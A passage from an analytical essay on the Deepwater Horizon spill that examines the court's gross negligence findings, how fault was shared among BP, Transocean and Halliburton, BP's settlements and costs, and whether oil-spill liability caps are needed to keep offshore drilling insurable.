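| 9:08 to 9:14 | The pumps stop for a separate check on whether fluid can go overboard, and Vidrine orders them restarted |
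| About 9:38 | Oil and gas rise past the blowout preventer |
| 9:49 | The first explosion |

The 1,400 pounds of pressure meant the well was open to the oil and gas in the rock. The kill line showed zero because something had blocked it, most likely a thick material drillers normally use to plug cracked rock. BP had some left over and pumped it in as a buffer between the mud and the seawater. Barbier found that BP did this to save time and disposal costs, although a contractor had warned that the material might plug small openings.

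The men on the rig attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect". No witness at the trial had ever heard of this being a reason to pass the test. When the other well site leader, Bob Kaluza, explained the theory in an email five days after the blowout, a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks.

The phone call did the most damage to BP's case. According to notes by BP's investigators, Vidrine told Hafle that there was pressure on the drill pipe but none on the kill line. Hafle answered that this couldn't happen in a properly set up test. Vidrine said he was satisfied with the result, and neither man ordered a new test. Oil and gas passed the blowout preventer 36 minutes after the call. Barbier found that stopping the pumps and closing one of the preventer's valves in that time would have secured the well.

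BP argued that Hafle wasn't sure which part of the test Vidrine was describing. Barbier thought Hafle could have asked, or looked at the well data on the computer at his desk. BP's published report on the accident left out the call, and Barbier inferred that its investigators had omitted it to avoid further blame. Neither Hafle nor Vidrine testified at the trial. In a summary of the ruling for the oil industry, the law firm BakerHostetler noted that some of the evidence that harmed BP came from its own internal investigation.

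Repeating the test would have been a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. Barbier found that failing to repeat it was an extreme departure from proper care and so met the government's definition of gross negligence.

The finding of recklessness is less secure. Barbier used a standard legal definition under which a person can be reckless if he knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to a serious danger, even if he doesn't recognize the danger himself. BP's definition required actual awareness of the risk. Barbier treated the two as essentially the same, but someone who sincerely believed in the bladder effect might be reckless under Barbier's definition and not under BP's.

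His second ground, however, comes closer to BP's definition. He found that eight negligent acts, including drilling the last 100 feet with little or no margin and skipping a test to evaluate the cement, together showed "a conscious disregard of known risks". BP asked him to change the ruling or hold a new trial, arguing that a key finding rested on testimony about the cement from Halliburton's expert. He refused, according to Biz New Orleans' *Judge Sticks To BP Gross Negligence Ruling*.

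### When employees' recklessness counts against the company

Vidrine and Hafle were not executives, and BP argued that it shouldn't pay higher penalties for their mistakes unless the company had authorized or approved them. Whether an employee's fault counts as the company's depends on which law applies:

| What is at stake | Whose fault counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cap under the Oil Pollution Act | The company, its employees, its agents and its contractors | BP had already waived the cap |
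| Higher Clean Water Act penalty | The company and its employees, as Barbier read the Act | BP faced the higher maximum |
| Punitive damages under maritime law in the Fifth Circuit | Officials who make company policy, or the policy itself | BP did not have to pay |
| Limit under the 1851 shipowners' law | The owner's managers, including for what they should have known | Transocean lost the limit |

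BP had a reasonable textual argument against the higher Clean Water Act penalty. The Oil Pollution Act mentions employees when it lists what lifts the cap, but the Clean Water Act doesn't mention them when it sets that penalty. BP said Congress must have left them out on purpose. Barbier replied that until 1990 the government could get the higher penalty only if the misconduct was within the "privity and knowledge" of the owner, operator or person in charge, which in practice meant someone senior had to be involved. Congress then deleted that condition, and BP's reading would have replaced it with a stricter one.

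BP did better on punitive damages. Barbier let claims for them proceed in August 2011, as JURIST's *Federal judge rules punitive damages available against BP* (2011) reported, and in 2014 he found that the conduct of BP's employees warranted them. But Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy, and under a 1989 Fifth Circuit precedent, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's recklessness only if the recklessness came from company policy or a policy-making official took part in it or approved it.

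Barbier applied the precedent reluctantly. It came from an accident in heavy fog involving a 46-foot crew boat. Running the boat was a minor part of its operator's business, whereas drilling wells like Macondo was the main purpose of the BP subsidiary involved. He reasoned that someone at BP had to decide whether the test had passed, and that this person's rank should make little legal difference. He added that BP would have been liable under the rules of two other federal appeals courts, the First and Ninth Circuits. Even then, only commercial fishermen and people who had suffered physical damage could have collected.

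### Transocean's attempt to limit its liability

Under maritime law, Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, but these shares did not affect BP's cap.

BP's share was the largest partly because it had contributed to most of Transocean's failures. It had moved the pressure test to the kill line, and by accepting the result, it probably led the crew to think the well was safe. BP also had time to consider its choices, while Transocean's crew made several of its worst mistakes within minutes, in a worsening emergency. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement egregious, and mentioned destroyed computer simulations, but he assigned no fault for it because the unstable cement hadn't caused the blowout. Halliburton's 3% was for missing warning signs while monitoring the well.

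He found Transocean and Halliburton negligent but not grossly negligent. This difference mattered to BP because gross negligence by either company would have voided the release from liability in that company's contract with BP.

Transocean also tried to use the 1851 law that limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the wreck. Van Hende and Wawryk put the limit it sought at $26.7 million, about a third of BP's cap. Once claimants prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused their losses, the owner must prove that it qualifies for the limit.

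Unlike BP, Transocean lost its limit through a court ruling after a trial. Barbier found three sets of failures that the company was responsible for or should have known about. The crew, who had too little training, followed the company's default policy and sent the oil and gas into a separator on the rig instead of overboard. Transocean had not properly maintained the blowout preventer. And the rig's master did not activate the system for disconnecting from the well in time. A working preventer or faster action by the master would probably not have prevented the explosions, but Barbier thought that either would probably have saved the rig and prevented the oil spill.

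## What BP paid, and under which law

By the end of 2017, BP had recorded $65.8 billion in pre-tax charges for the oil spill. About $34 billion of its spending went on damages that the $75 million cap would have limited if BP hadn't waived it and the courts had upheld it. But given Judge Barbier's later findings on BP's conduct, the company would almost certainly have lost the cap anyway, in which case the waiver cost it very little.

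### How the bill grew

In July 2016 BP announced that it could now estimate all its remaining material liabilities, and put the total at $61.6 billion. It reported $62.6 billion at the end of the year, and the total rose by another $3.2 billion in 2017, mainly because business claims cost more than it had expected. In the second quarter of 2018 BP charged a further $319 million, after tax, for business claims and other litigation (BP, 2018).

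Some press reports give a much higher figure. Business Recorder's *BP annual profit slides to $4.0 billion on lower oil prices* put the total close to $75 billion after counting a $2.4 billion "hit" in 2019 and another $1 billion expected in 2020. But BP described the $2.4 billion as payments, and by then it was mostly paying off debts it had charged to its accounts years earlier, so the $75 billion probably counts some money twice.

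### The criminal plea and the securities penalty

In November 2012 BP agreed to settle two sets of federal claims. Its subsidiary BP Exploration & Production pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including felony manslaughter, environmental crimes and obstruction of Congress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The court sentenced the subsidiary to pay $4 billion.

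Less than a third of that was a criminal fine. Canadian Underwriter's *BP reaches settlement with U.S. authorities related to Deepwater Horizon* (2012) breaks the total into $1.256 billion in fines, $2.394 billion for the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation and $350 million for the National Academy of Sciences. BP also agreed to pay $525 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused it of misleading investors about how fast the oil was flowing. Together the two settlements came to about $4.5 billion. BP (2012) expected them to add only about $3.85 billion to its total charge, probably in part because it would pay in installments over several years, and accountants value a future payment less than an immediate one.

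The liability cap didn't apply to any of this money, even though 60% of the criminal payment went to restoring natural resources, which capped damages are also meant to fund.

### The 2016 settlement with governments

BP's largest settlement was with the United States and the five Gulf states: Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. The federal part was a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The parties announced the outline in July 2015 and filed the decree that October. The government received 28,000 public comments on it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Motion to Enter Settlement with BP*. The court approved the decree in April 2016.

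The figures below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*.

| Payment | $ billions | Would the cap have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | 5.5 | No |
| Natural resource damages | 8.1 | Yes |
| Harm to natural resources discovered later | Up to 0.7 | Yes |
| Costs of assessing the harm, other federal expenses and a fraud investigation | 0.6 | In part |
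| Economic losses of the five states | 4.9 | Yes |
| Economic losses of local governments | Up to 1.0 | Yes |
| **Total** | **Up to 20.8** | |

BP had valued the same deal at about $18.7 billion in July 2015, according to NOAA, the federal ocean agency. In Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015), the company said the October filing contained no new payments. About $1 billion of the difference between the two figures was money BP had already promised for early restoration projects, which only the Justice Department counted.

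BP owed the restoration money under several laws, so a cap on damages would have removed only part of it. The Gulf received $14.9 billion: $8.1 billion in natural resource damages, $2.4 billion from the criminal plea, and $4.4 billion under the RESTORE Act, which gave the Gulf 80% of the Clean Water Act penalty. If the cap had held, the plea and the penalty would still have provided $6.8 billion.

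### Counting the barrels

The maximum Clean Water Act penalty depended on how much oil reached the sea. The rate for gross negligence was $4,300 a barrel, so every extra 100,000 barrels raised the maximum by $430 million.

No meter had measured the flow, so experts for each side estimated it from pressure readings, the properties of the rock and the size of the reservoir. The government estimated that 5 million barrels had left the reservoir, and BP estimated 3.26 million. In his Phase Two findings in January 2015, Barbier acknowledged that nobody could know the precise volume and settled on 4 million. He then subtracted the 810,000 barrels that both sides agreed ships had collected before the oil reached the sea.

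| | Government's figure | Court's figure | BP's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels that left the reservoir | 5.00 million | 4.00 million | 3.26 million |
| Barrels that reached the sea | 4.19 million | 3.19 million | 2.45 million |
| Maximum penalty at $4,300 a barrel | $18.0 billion | $13.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Maximum penalty at $1,100 a barrel | $4.6 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion |

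A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the court's figure is about 134 million gallons. The Congressional Research Service's earlier figure of more than 200 million gallons is close to the government's estimate of all the oil that left the reservoir.

The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty by $10.2 billion, far more than the dispute over the number of barrels spilled affected it. The maximum would have been $10.5 billion if the court had accepted BP's estimate of the volume but still found gross negligence, and $4.6 billion if it had accepted the government's higher estimate but not found gross negligence.

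BP settled for a penalty of $5.5 billion, or about $1,724 a barrel. That is 40% of the $13.7 billion maximum, and $2 billion more than the $3.5 billion maximum that would have applied without the finding of gross negligence. WGBH's *U.S. Settles Claims Against BP Over Deepwater Horizon Spill For $20 Billion* (2015) noted that the government was accepting less than it might have collected in court. But a judge could also have set the penalty below the maximum. Judges have to consider, among other things, how hard the company tried to limit the damage and how the penalty would affect it. BP could also have kept appealing the finding of gross negligence, and if it had won, the lower maximum would have applied.

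### How claimants fared

People and businesses that lost money had two main ways to get paid without going to trial. Kenneth Feinberg ran the first, a claims process that began in August 2010 and drew on BP's $20 billion trust. In 2012 a court-supervised program replaced it, under a class settlement between BP and the lawyers leading the private lawsuits. A class settlement covers everyone who fits its definition and doesn't opt out.

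Feinberg's process paid many claimants quickly. Private claimants had received nearly $1.9 billion within six months of the blowout. Until late November 2010, it made emergency payments without requiring claimants to give up any rights. After that, claimants could keep filing for interim losses, or accept a final payment and sign a release giving up their right to sue BP and the other companies over the spill. Anyone who had already received a payment could also sign the same release in exchange for a fixed sum of $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business, with no further proof of loss.

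These quick payments suited people whose remaining losses were small, but were risky for everyone else. Suppose a charter-boat company took $25,000 in early 2011 because it was behind on its loan, and its customers then stayed away for two more summers, costing it $90,000. The company would have signed away its right to claim the other $65,000, even though BP had promised to pay all legitimate claims.

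The 2012 program, which opened on 4 June, was much slower. BP reported that by the end of 2017 the program had awarded $14.2 billion for economic and property damage but paid only $11.2 billion. Most of the difference was for business claims that BP or the claimants had appealed or could still appeal. A year earlier, BP had expected to pay most of the outstanding claims in 2017. It now expected the payments to take several more years, so some businesses would wait about a decade for compensation.

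Most of the dispute was over whether a business had to prove that the spill caused its losses. The settlement used formulas instead of individual proof. Many businesses near the coast didn't have to show a link to the spill. Others could qualify if their revenue had dropped after the spill and recovered the following year.

Suppose a dentist 150 miles inland closed her practice for part of the summer of 2010 to have a baby, then returned to work full-time. Her revenue would fall and recover in the pattern that qualified for payment, although the spill had not caused the drop. BP argued that the program was paying many claims like this and asked the courts to require proof that the spill had caused each loss. The Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2014 that the settlement BP had signed didn't require that proof, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

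BP's complaint about individual claims was reasonable, but it had agreed to the formulas. To prove what caused each loss, tens of thousands of small businesses would have needed financial experts, and many couldn't have afforded them. Using a formula means paying some undeserving claims so that the others are paid sooner.

A second dispute was over accounting, because BP wanted the program to match revenue with the expenses that produced it. If a builder buys materials in March and gets paid for the job in July, his books show a bad March and a good July, even though he earned the money steadily. Calculations that compare particular months can then find a loss that never happened, or miss a real one. The courts argued for years over how far the program could rearrange a claimant's accounts, and BP cited a May 2017 Fifth Circuit decision on this point as one reason it set aside another $2.6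 billion that year.

People who opted out of the settlement or were excluded from it had to pursue their own cases. In February 2016 the court estimated that more than 85,000 of them had valid claims for economic loss. BP said that by July the vast majority had settled or had their cases dismissed, but it didn't publish the amounts.

### What the other companies paid

BP recorded $5.7 billion in settlements from its partners and contractors, which it subtracted from its own costs. The co-lessees paid almost all of it, with $4 billion from Anadarko and nearly $1.1 billion from MOEX's parent company. The credits were so large that BP reported a net gain of $3.7 billion on the spill for 2011.

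The other companies also paid governments and claimants directly. Transocean paid a $1 billion Clean Water Act penalty and $400 million in criminal fines and penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. MOEX settled with the federal government for $90 million, and the court ordered Anadarko to pay a $159.5 million penalty. Halliburton agreed in 2014 to pay private claimants about $1.1 billion.

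These sums have little to do with the shares of fault Barbier assigned. Transocean had 30% of the fault but paid the federal government only $1.4 billion, about 2% of BP's total charge. Anadarko, which could not be held negligent, paid almost three times the amount of Transocean's federal settlements. Who paid depended more on Anadarko's lease and Transocean's contract with BP.

### Charges, cash and tax

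A company records a charge when it can estimate a cost, which may be years before it pays. In 2015, for example, BP recorded a $12 billion charge for the spill but paid only $1.1 billion. In 2016 it recorded a $7.1 billion charge and paid $7.1 billion.

BP recorded its entire $20 billion commitment to the trust as an expense in 2010 and finished paying the money in by 2012. By 2014, BP had assigned $20 billion in costs to the trust, and the cash ran out in the first half of 2016. The trust could pay private claims, state and local claims, response costs and natural resource damages, but not fines.

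At the end of 2017 BP still owed about $16.9 billion for the spill, so it had paid around $49 billion of the $65.8 billion, net of its partners' contributions. It is paying the Clean Water Act penalty over 15 years and the states' economic claims over 18. BP recorded the $5.5 billion penalty as a charge of $4.1 billion because it discounts the later installments. It paid $1.1 billion after tax in the second quarter of 2020, including its scheduled annual payment (BP, 2020). It paid another $1.2 billion before tax in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

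BP's total in July 2016 was $61.6 billion before tax but $44.0 billion after it, because most of what BP spent on the spill reduced its taxable profit. At the 35% federal rate of the time, each $100 of deductible costs saved it $35, so the $17.6 billion saving corresponds to about $50 billion of deductible costs. Fines and penalties generally aren't deductible, which is one reason the saving was less than 35% of the total.

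BP's shareholders bore the $44.0 billion. The other $17.6 billion was tax that governments, mostly the US federal government, would not collect. Taxpayers bore that part through higher taxes, more public borrowing or less public spending. Companies can usually deduct the cost of compensating people they harm, so the deduction wasn't a special favor to BP.

BP later lost some of the tax saving. It had expected to deduct future payments at a 35% tax rate, but in December 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate to 21%. BP wrote down its expected tax savings by $3 billion, so the spill cost it more in 2017 after tax ($5.4 billion) than before tax ($3.2 billion).

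### What the waiver cost BP

Estimating the cost of the waiver requires separating the payments the cap would have limited from those it never covered. BP reports its costs by type rather than by statute, so the table combines BP's 2017 accounts, the settlement terms, and BP's figures for claims paid by the end of 2016.

| Cost | $ billions |
|---|---|
| **Never subject to the cap** | **23.1** |
| Response and clean-up | 14.3 |
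| Clean Water Act penalty, discounted | 4.1 |
| Criminal plea and securities penalty of 2012 | 4.5 |
| Settlement with investors in 2016 | 0.2 |
| **Capped if BP had not waived** | **34.1** |
| Environmental costs, mainly natural resource damages | 8.5 |
| Economic losses of the five states | 4.9 |
| Claims paid by the trust and settlement funds by the end of 2016 | 20.7 |
| **Disputed or impossible to separate** | **14.3** |
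| Other claims, legal costs and administration | 11.5 |
| Other costs | 1.3 |
| Finance costs | 1.5 |
| **Received from other companies** | **−5.7** |
| **Total** | **65.8** |

BP reported $41.8 billion for litigation and claims. Subtracting the 2012 settlements, the investors' settlement, the states' losses and the $20.7 billion in claims leaves the $11.5 billion. This remainder includes claims by local governments and people who opted out, business claims that BP paid later or still owed, and lawyers' fees.

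If the cap had applied, BP would have owed $75 million instead of the $34.1 billion in the middle group. The saving of about $34.0 billion would have come out of compensation for claims by businesses and individuals, the states' lost revenue, and harm to natural resources.

The true saving could be higher or lower. It would be about $45.5 billion if all of the $11.5 billion was for capped damages, but some of that $11.5 billion clearly wasn't. BP's partners would also have contributed less if there had been fewer damages to share, which would make the saving smaller. Subtracting everything they paid BP reduces it to about $28.4 billion, but this probably subtracts too much, because some of their money went toward the clean-up.

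Some claimants might have recovered the same losses under another law. State law was unlikely to help them, because Barbier dismissed the state-law claims in August 2011. Commercial fishermen and people whose property the oil had damaged had a better chance under maritime law. The 2012 settlement set aside $2.3 billion for the seafood industry, and if BP would have owed all of that under maritime law, the low estimate falls to about $26 billion. Some of the $20.7 billion also went to medical claims, which the Act doesn't cover, and to businesses whose losses the spill may not have caused.

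A reasonable range is therefore $26 billion to $45.5 billion before tax, with a central estimate of $34 billion. If BP could deduct all $34 billion at a 35% tax rate, the waiver cost its shareholders about $22 billion after tax.

All of these figures apply only if BP would have kept the cap. To keep it, BP would have had to overturn on appeal both Barbier's finding of gross negligence and his finding of a breach of the cementing rule. So in hindsight, the waiver probably cost BP almost nothing, apart from making it pay some claims sooner.

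In October 2010 BP couldn't have known how a judge would rule or how large the claims would become, so its waiver gave up a chance of saving money. If that chance was 10%, the waiver had an expected cost of $3.4 billion, and if it was 25%, $8.5 billion. The expected cost would exceed $17 billion only if the chance was above 50%.

The Clean Water Act penalty does not belong in these sums because it did not depend on BP's waiver of the cap. A finding of gross negligence raised the maximum penalty from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP would also have had to avoid that finding to keep the cap, but avoiding it would have lowered the maximum penalty with or without the waiver.

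If BP had kept the cap and won in court, other people would have borne most of the losses it avoided paying for, because the federal trust fund could have covered at most $1 billion of the $34 billion.

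## Do caps keep hazardous industries insurable?

The usual argument for liability caps, that they keep hazardous industries insurable, has four steps:

1. Insurers can cover a risk only if they know the most it can cost them.
2. Without a cap, they will therefore refuse cover or charge more than companies can afford.
3. Without insurance, companies will leave the industry, or stay in it unable to pay for the harm they cause.
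4. The industry is worth keeping.

Insurers of offshore oil cover only a limited loss, which supports the first step of the argument for caps. But insurers can set that limit in their own policies, so it doesn't follow that a statute has to limit what the oil company owes.

### Why insurers need a limit

Insurance works best for losses that are small, frequent and unconnected. A company that insures 100,000 cars can predict roughly how many will crash next year. Deepwater blowouts are rare and very expensive, so averages are much less useful for predicting an insurer's losses.

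Suppose an insurer covers 40 deepwater wells, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a blowout that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year, or $5 million per well. But the blowout could come in the first year, so the insurer needs $10 billion available from the start. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the annual cost rises by $800 million and the premium rises to $25 million per well, four-fifths of which pays for keeping the money available.

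Insurers also have to estimate how likely a large spill is. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster* (King 2010), a briefing for Congress, cites oil industry figures showing that 17 US offshore blowouts between 1964 and April 2010 had spilled about 249,000 barrels in total. Half of them released 400 barrels or less. By the court's estimate, Macondo put almost 13 times as much oil into the sea as all 17 combined. An underwriter who looked only at the US record would have missed the possibility of such a spill, although a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, had released 3.5 million barrels in 1979 and 1980.

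Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Congress in 2010 that energy insurers could typically offer about $1 billion of liability cover, and perhaps $1.5 billion in some cases. According to ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig Speaks to Congressional Panel*, he said they "simply cannot provide $10 billion". Energy insurers worldwide collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums, so one $10 billion loss would have exceeded three years' premiums. Hartwig was arguing against a bill to raise the cap to $10 billion, so he had a reason to stress the difficulties. But an insurance broker, whose business is arranging cover, gave the Senate similar figures.

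### A liability cap and a policy limit

Suppose a company with unlimited liability buys a $500 million policy and then causes $2 billion of harm. The insurer pays $500 million and the company owes the remaining $1.5 billion. If a statute had capped the company's liability at $500 million, the insurer would have paid the same amount. The cap would only have shifted the remaining $1.5 billion loss from the company to its victims.

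The Oil Pollution Act never capped an offshore operator's clean-up costs, yet insurers sold cover for them up to a limit stated in the policy. This is the best evidence that offshore insurers could offer cover without a statutory cap.

Insurers can fairly reply that a policy limit holds only as far as courts enforce it. King notes that insurers came under pressure to read their policies generously after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that courts reinterpreted some exclusions for water damage after Hurricane Katrina. Insurers also complained that the Oil Pollution Act let claimants seek payment directly from them, which made it harder to control payments through policy terms. But those direct claims were tied to an operator's proof that it could pay, and the Act never required proof of more than $150 million.

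One accident can trigger many policies, which is a harder problem. Canadian Underwriter reported that Halliburton had more than $1 billion of liability insurance and that Cameron, which made the blowout preventer, had $500 million. An insurer with a share in several of these policies could lose far more than its share of any one of them. It can control this risk by tracking which clients work on the same wells. A cap on the operator's damages wouldn't remove the risk, because the cap doesn't apply to workers' injuries or the loss of the rig.

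### What insurers would cover in 2010

*Energy Insurance Market Capacity for Third Party Pollution Liability* (Baron, 2010), a broker's testimony, gives the most detailed figures for the market at the time of the spill. It separates what insurers would usually commit to a single risk from what they could commit in theory. Its liability figures cover US waters.

| Type of cover | Usual commitment | Theoretical maximum |
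|---|---|---|
| Liability to other people, including for pollution | $1.25–1.5 billion | About $1.9 billion |
| Regaining control of a well, redrilling it and cleaning up | $600–750 million | About $1 billion |
| Certificates that an operator can pay under the Oil Pollution Act | $200 million at most | – |

The usual commitment for liability was 17 to 20 times the $75 million cap. So even if insurers did need a cap, the argument would have supported one of perhaps $1 billion. (It would have been somewhat lower for companies that couldn't get the full amount, and the same policies also had to pay for injuries and other accidents.)

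Policies often paid less than their stated limit. One standard form covered pollution only if the company discovered it within seven days and reported it within 40, and the company's legal costs counted toward the limit. Insurers also usually reduced the limit to match the company's share of the well. With a 25% share, like Anadarko's at Macondo, a $1 billion policy would provide only $250 million. Without a cap, that company could still owe all the damages under joint and several liability.

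The Act's own insurance requirement did little to fill this gap. Operators in federal waters had to show that they could pay $35 million for every 35,000 barrels, or fraction of 35,000, in their worst possible spill, up to $150 million. At that rate, an operator would have had to show about $3.2 billion for a spill as large as Macondo's, more than 20 times the maximum.

Most operators met the requirement with an insurance certificate. Baron told the Senate that these certificates were "not true risk transfer", because the operator typically agreed to repay whatever the insurer paid out. The insurer lost money only if the operator couldn't repay it, so it had more reason to check the operator's finances than the condition of its wells. However, insurers often asked for evidence of other insurance, which could transfer some of the risk.

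### BP's own insurer and Transocean's policies

BP insured itself through Jupiter, a captive insurer, which is one that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. Canadian Underwriter reported that Jupiter had $6 billion in capital, bought no outside reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and would pay at most $700 million per accident for physical damage and lost business. Nobody expected it to pay for clean-up or claims by other people.

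Jupiter, an insurer BP owned, set aside the full $700 million, and BP bore any further losses, according to Milliman's *Deepwater Horizon*. The $700 million was BP's own money and equaled about 1% of the $65.8 billion BP eventually charged to its accounts. Milliman mentions that BP also had some cover through Lloyd's of London, while King wrote that BP did not buy insurance. Either way, insurance paid for very little of BP's share.

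Deepwater Horizon counts against the argument that companies leave a hazardous industry when they can't insure it. BP was one of the largest operators in the Gulf, and it drilled in deep water with almost no outside insurance against a blowout. The liability cap can't fully explain why BP was willing to do this, because the cap didn't limit clean-up costs.

After the spill, BP tried to claim under Transocean's insurance, which provided about $750 million of cover according to *Deepwater Horizon Ruling Keeps Policyholders On Toes* (Sistrunk, 2015). BP's drilling contract with Transocean made BP an "additional insured", a company that can claim under another company's policy. In February 2015, the Supreme Court of Texas ruled against BP in *In re Deepwater Horizon*, with one of the nine justices dissenting.

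The court read the policies together with the drilling contract. Reed Smith's *Recent Developments in Additional Insured Coverage* (2015) explains that BP was an additional insured only for the liabilities Transocean had taken on in that contract. BP had taken on liability for pollution from below the surface, so Transocean's policies didn't cover BP for the oil from the well. The court distinguished a 2008 case about a refinery owner's cover under its contractor's policy.

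A ruling for BP would have covered just over 1% of its total charge. The case matters more as an example of how insurers limit their losses. The policy capped the amount they would pay, and the underlying contract excluded the largest loss from coverage. But BP and the insurers took almost five years to establish who was covered for what, so private limits can take as long to settle as statutory ones.

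### Premiums and drilling after the spill

Baron's account in June 2010 suggests that the catastrophic losses of that April did not drive insurers away. He said they had at first offered less cover and quoted higher premiums, but within seven weeks of the blowout the higher prices had led some of them to consider offering more. One insurer was quoting an additional $500 million or $1 billion of liability cover, although Baron had already counted part of this in his theoretical maximum. He still didn't expect the market to provide enough cover to meet the limits Congress was then considering.

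Later reports from that year disagree about how far the market tightened. In July the broker Marsh found that capacity had not shrunk and expected modest price increases in parts of the market the spill hadn't directly affected (Insurance Journal, *Marsh*, 2010). In August Insurance Journal (2010) quoted Jim Pierce of Marsh, who saw a "disconnect" between what underwriters said and what they did. But in September Collins (2010) reported in *Energy market changes after spill* that liability rates had risen by as much as 100% and that insurers had cut the most they would cover on a single offshore property by up to a third.

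These accounts are compatible if liability cover for offshore wells became much more expensive while the rest of the market changed little. Prices had also been low before the spill, because insurers had more capacity than they could sell. Doubling a low price is hard on a small operator, but cover is still available.

The market for very large liabilities has stayed small. Willis Towers Watson, the successor to Baron's firm, later estimated that only about $800 million of liability cover was really available during a shortage, according to Insurance Insider's *Energy liability contraction leaves just $800mn of 'real' capacity available*. A Willis executive said in GARP's *Insurance Shortfall in the Energy Sector* that companies couldn't buy commercial cover for third-party pollution claims and might need up to $50 billion more insurance. The claim that companies couldn't buy cover seems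 too strong for the whole market, given the policies on sale in 2010, but it is fair for a loss as large as BP's.

In 2026 Global Reinsurance reported that insurance capacity for oil and gas exploration and production had passed $10 billion, a record and the sum Hartwig had called impossible. But Willis counts liability insurance as a separate market. WTW's *Energy Market Review* (2025) also explains that its capacity figures are theoretical maximums for any one risk, so an operator shouldn't expect to buy that much.

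Drilling is a poor test of the argument. The federal government suspended deepwater drilling for several months in 2010, so a fall in activity that year is weak evidence about insurance. In the longer run, the industry and its insurers stayed in the Gulf. In 2026 Lockton, another broker, said premiums for well-control insurance there had risen by around 10% to 20% after recent losses, while large, well-run operators elsewhere were getting reductions of 20% to 30%.

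None of this shows what would have happened if Congress had abolished the cap. But clean-up costs were never capped, and from 2014 Barbier's ruling on cementing made the cap unreliable in the kind of accident insurers fear most. Insurers kept selling policies with coverage limits, at higher prices.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

A company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent larger losses. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases.

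In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *L*. Society does best when the company minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral company with only *y* in assets minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. If *y* is smaller than *L*, it tends to spend too little on care. A liability cap has the same effect, because it replaces *L* with the amount of the cap.

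Suppose a blowout would cause $1,000 million of harm, and a company can choose among three levels of safety spending. The table shows the company's safety spending plus its expected liability, in millions of dollars a year. In each column, the company would choose the level with the lowest total, shown in bold.

| Safety spending | Annual chance of a blowout | Company that can pay everything | Company with $300 million | Either company with a $75 million cap |
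|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 | 12 | **3** |
| 2 | 2% | 22 | **8** | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1% | **16** | 9 | 6.75 |

The rich company spends $6 million on safety if it has to pay for all the harm. The company with $300 million spends only $2 million, which doubles the risk. With a cap of $75 million, both spend nothing, and the risk doubles again. So a cap gives a rich company the same incentive to underspend that a poor one already has, and makes the poor one's stronger.

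For the company with $300 million, the cap saves $5 million a year. But it raises the losses victims can expect to bear from $14 million to $37 million a year, partly because they recover less after a blowout and partly because blowouts become more likely.

Real operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can kill their workers and destroy a rig and a well, and they face fines, regulators and uncapped clean-up costs. The Oil Pollution Act's cap therefore probably affected safety much less than the table shows. I wouldn't infer from the table that the cap caused the Macondo blowout, and BP's decisions there turned out badly for BP even financially.

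Shavell also explains why such companies buy too little insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else, so he may sensibly decline. The market capacity reported in 2010 may therefore have been small partly because few companies wanted huge policies when the law capped their damages and their own assets capped the rest. Hartwig himself expected a higher liability limit to increase demand, though he thought the increased demand would exhaust the supply.

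One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that this works well if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and the requirement can make accidents more likely. At Macondo, an insurer could have inspected the maintenance of the blowout preventer, but it would have had much more trouble predicting that the crew and BP's senior men on the rig would explain away 1,400 pounds of pressure on the evening of 20 April.

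Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this danger grows with the size of the policy, since a company with more cover has less of its own money at stake. Insurers can respond with deductibles, inspections, safety conditions and premiums based on each company's record. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurers can reduce catastrophic accidents under the right conditions, but also documents cases where they failed to. If insurance sometimes makes companies less careful, keeping an industry insured isn't enough to justify a cap.

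### Why BP could pay

BP could pay because it was very large and had years to do it. Trial lawyers who opposed the cap pointed out that BP made $62 million a day in the first quarter of 2010, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Liability Cap Hike Could Drive Drillers Out of U.S. Waters, Institute Warns* (2010). At that rate, it would earn the amount of the cap in about 29 hours and the $20 billion it promised to its trust in less than 11 months.

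BP could pay the $20 billion in installments. Under the original schedule, as GAO described it, BP would pay $5 billion by the end of 2010 and then $1.25 billion a quarter until the end of 2013. BP also suspended its dividend and sold assets. Its payments for the spill averaged a little over $6 billion a year through the end of 2017.

Even so, the payments depended on a decision by the parent company. The Coast Guard had designated two subsidiaries as responsible parties, BP Exploration & Production and its guarantor, BP Corporation North America, but not the London-based parent that owned the worldwide business. Courts don't normally make shareholders, including parent companies, pay a company's debts.

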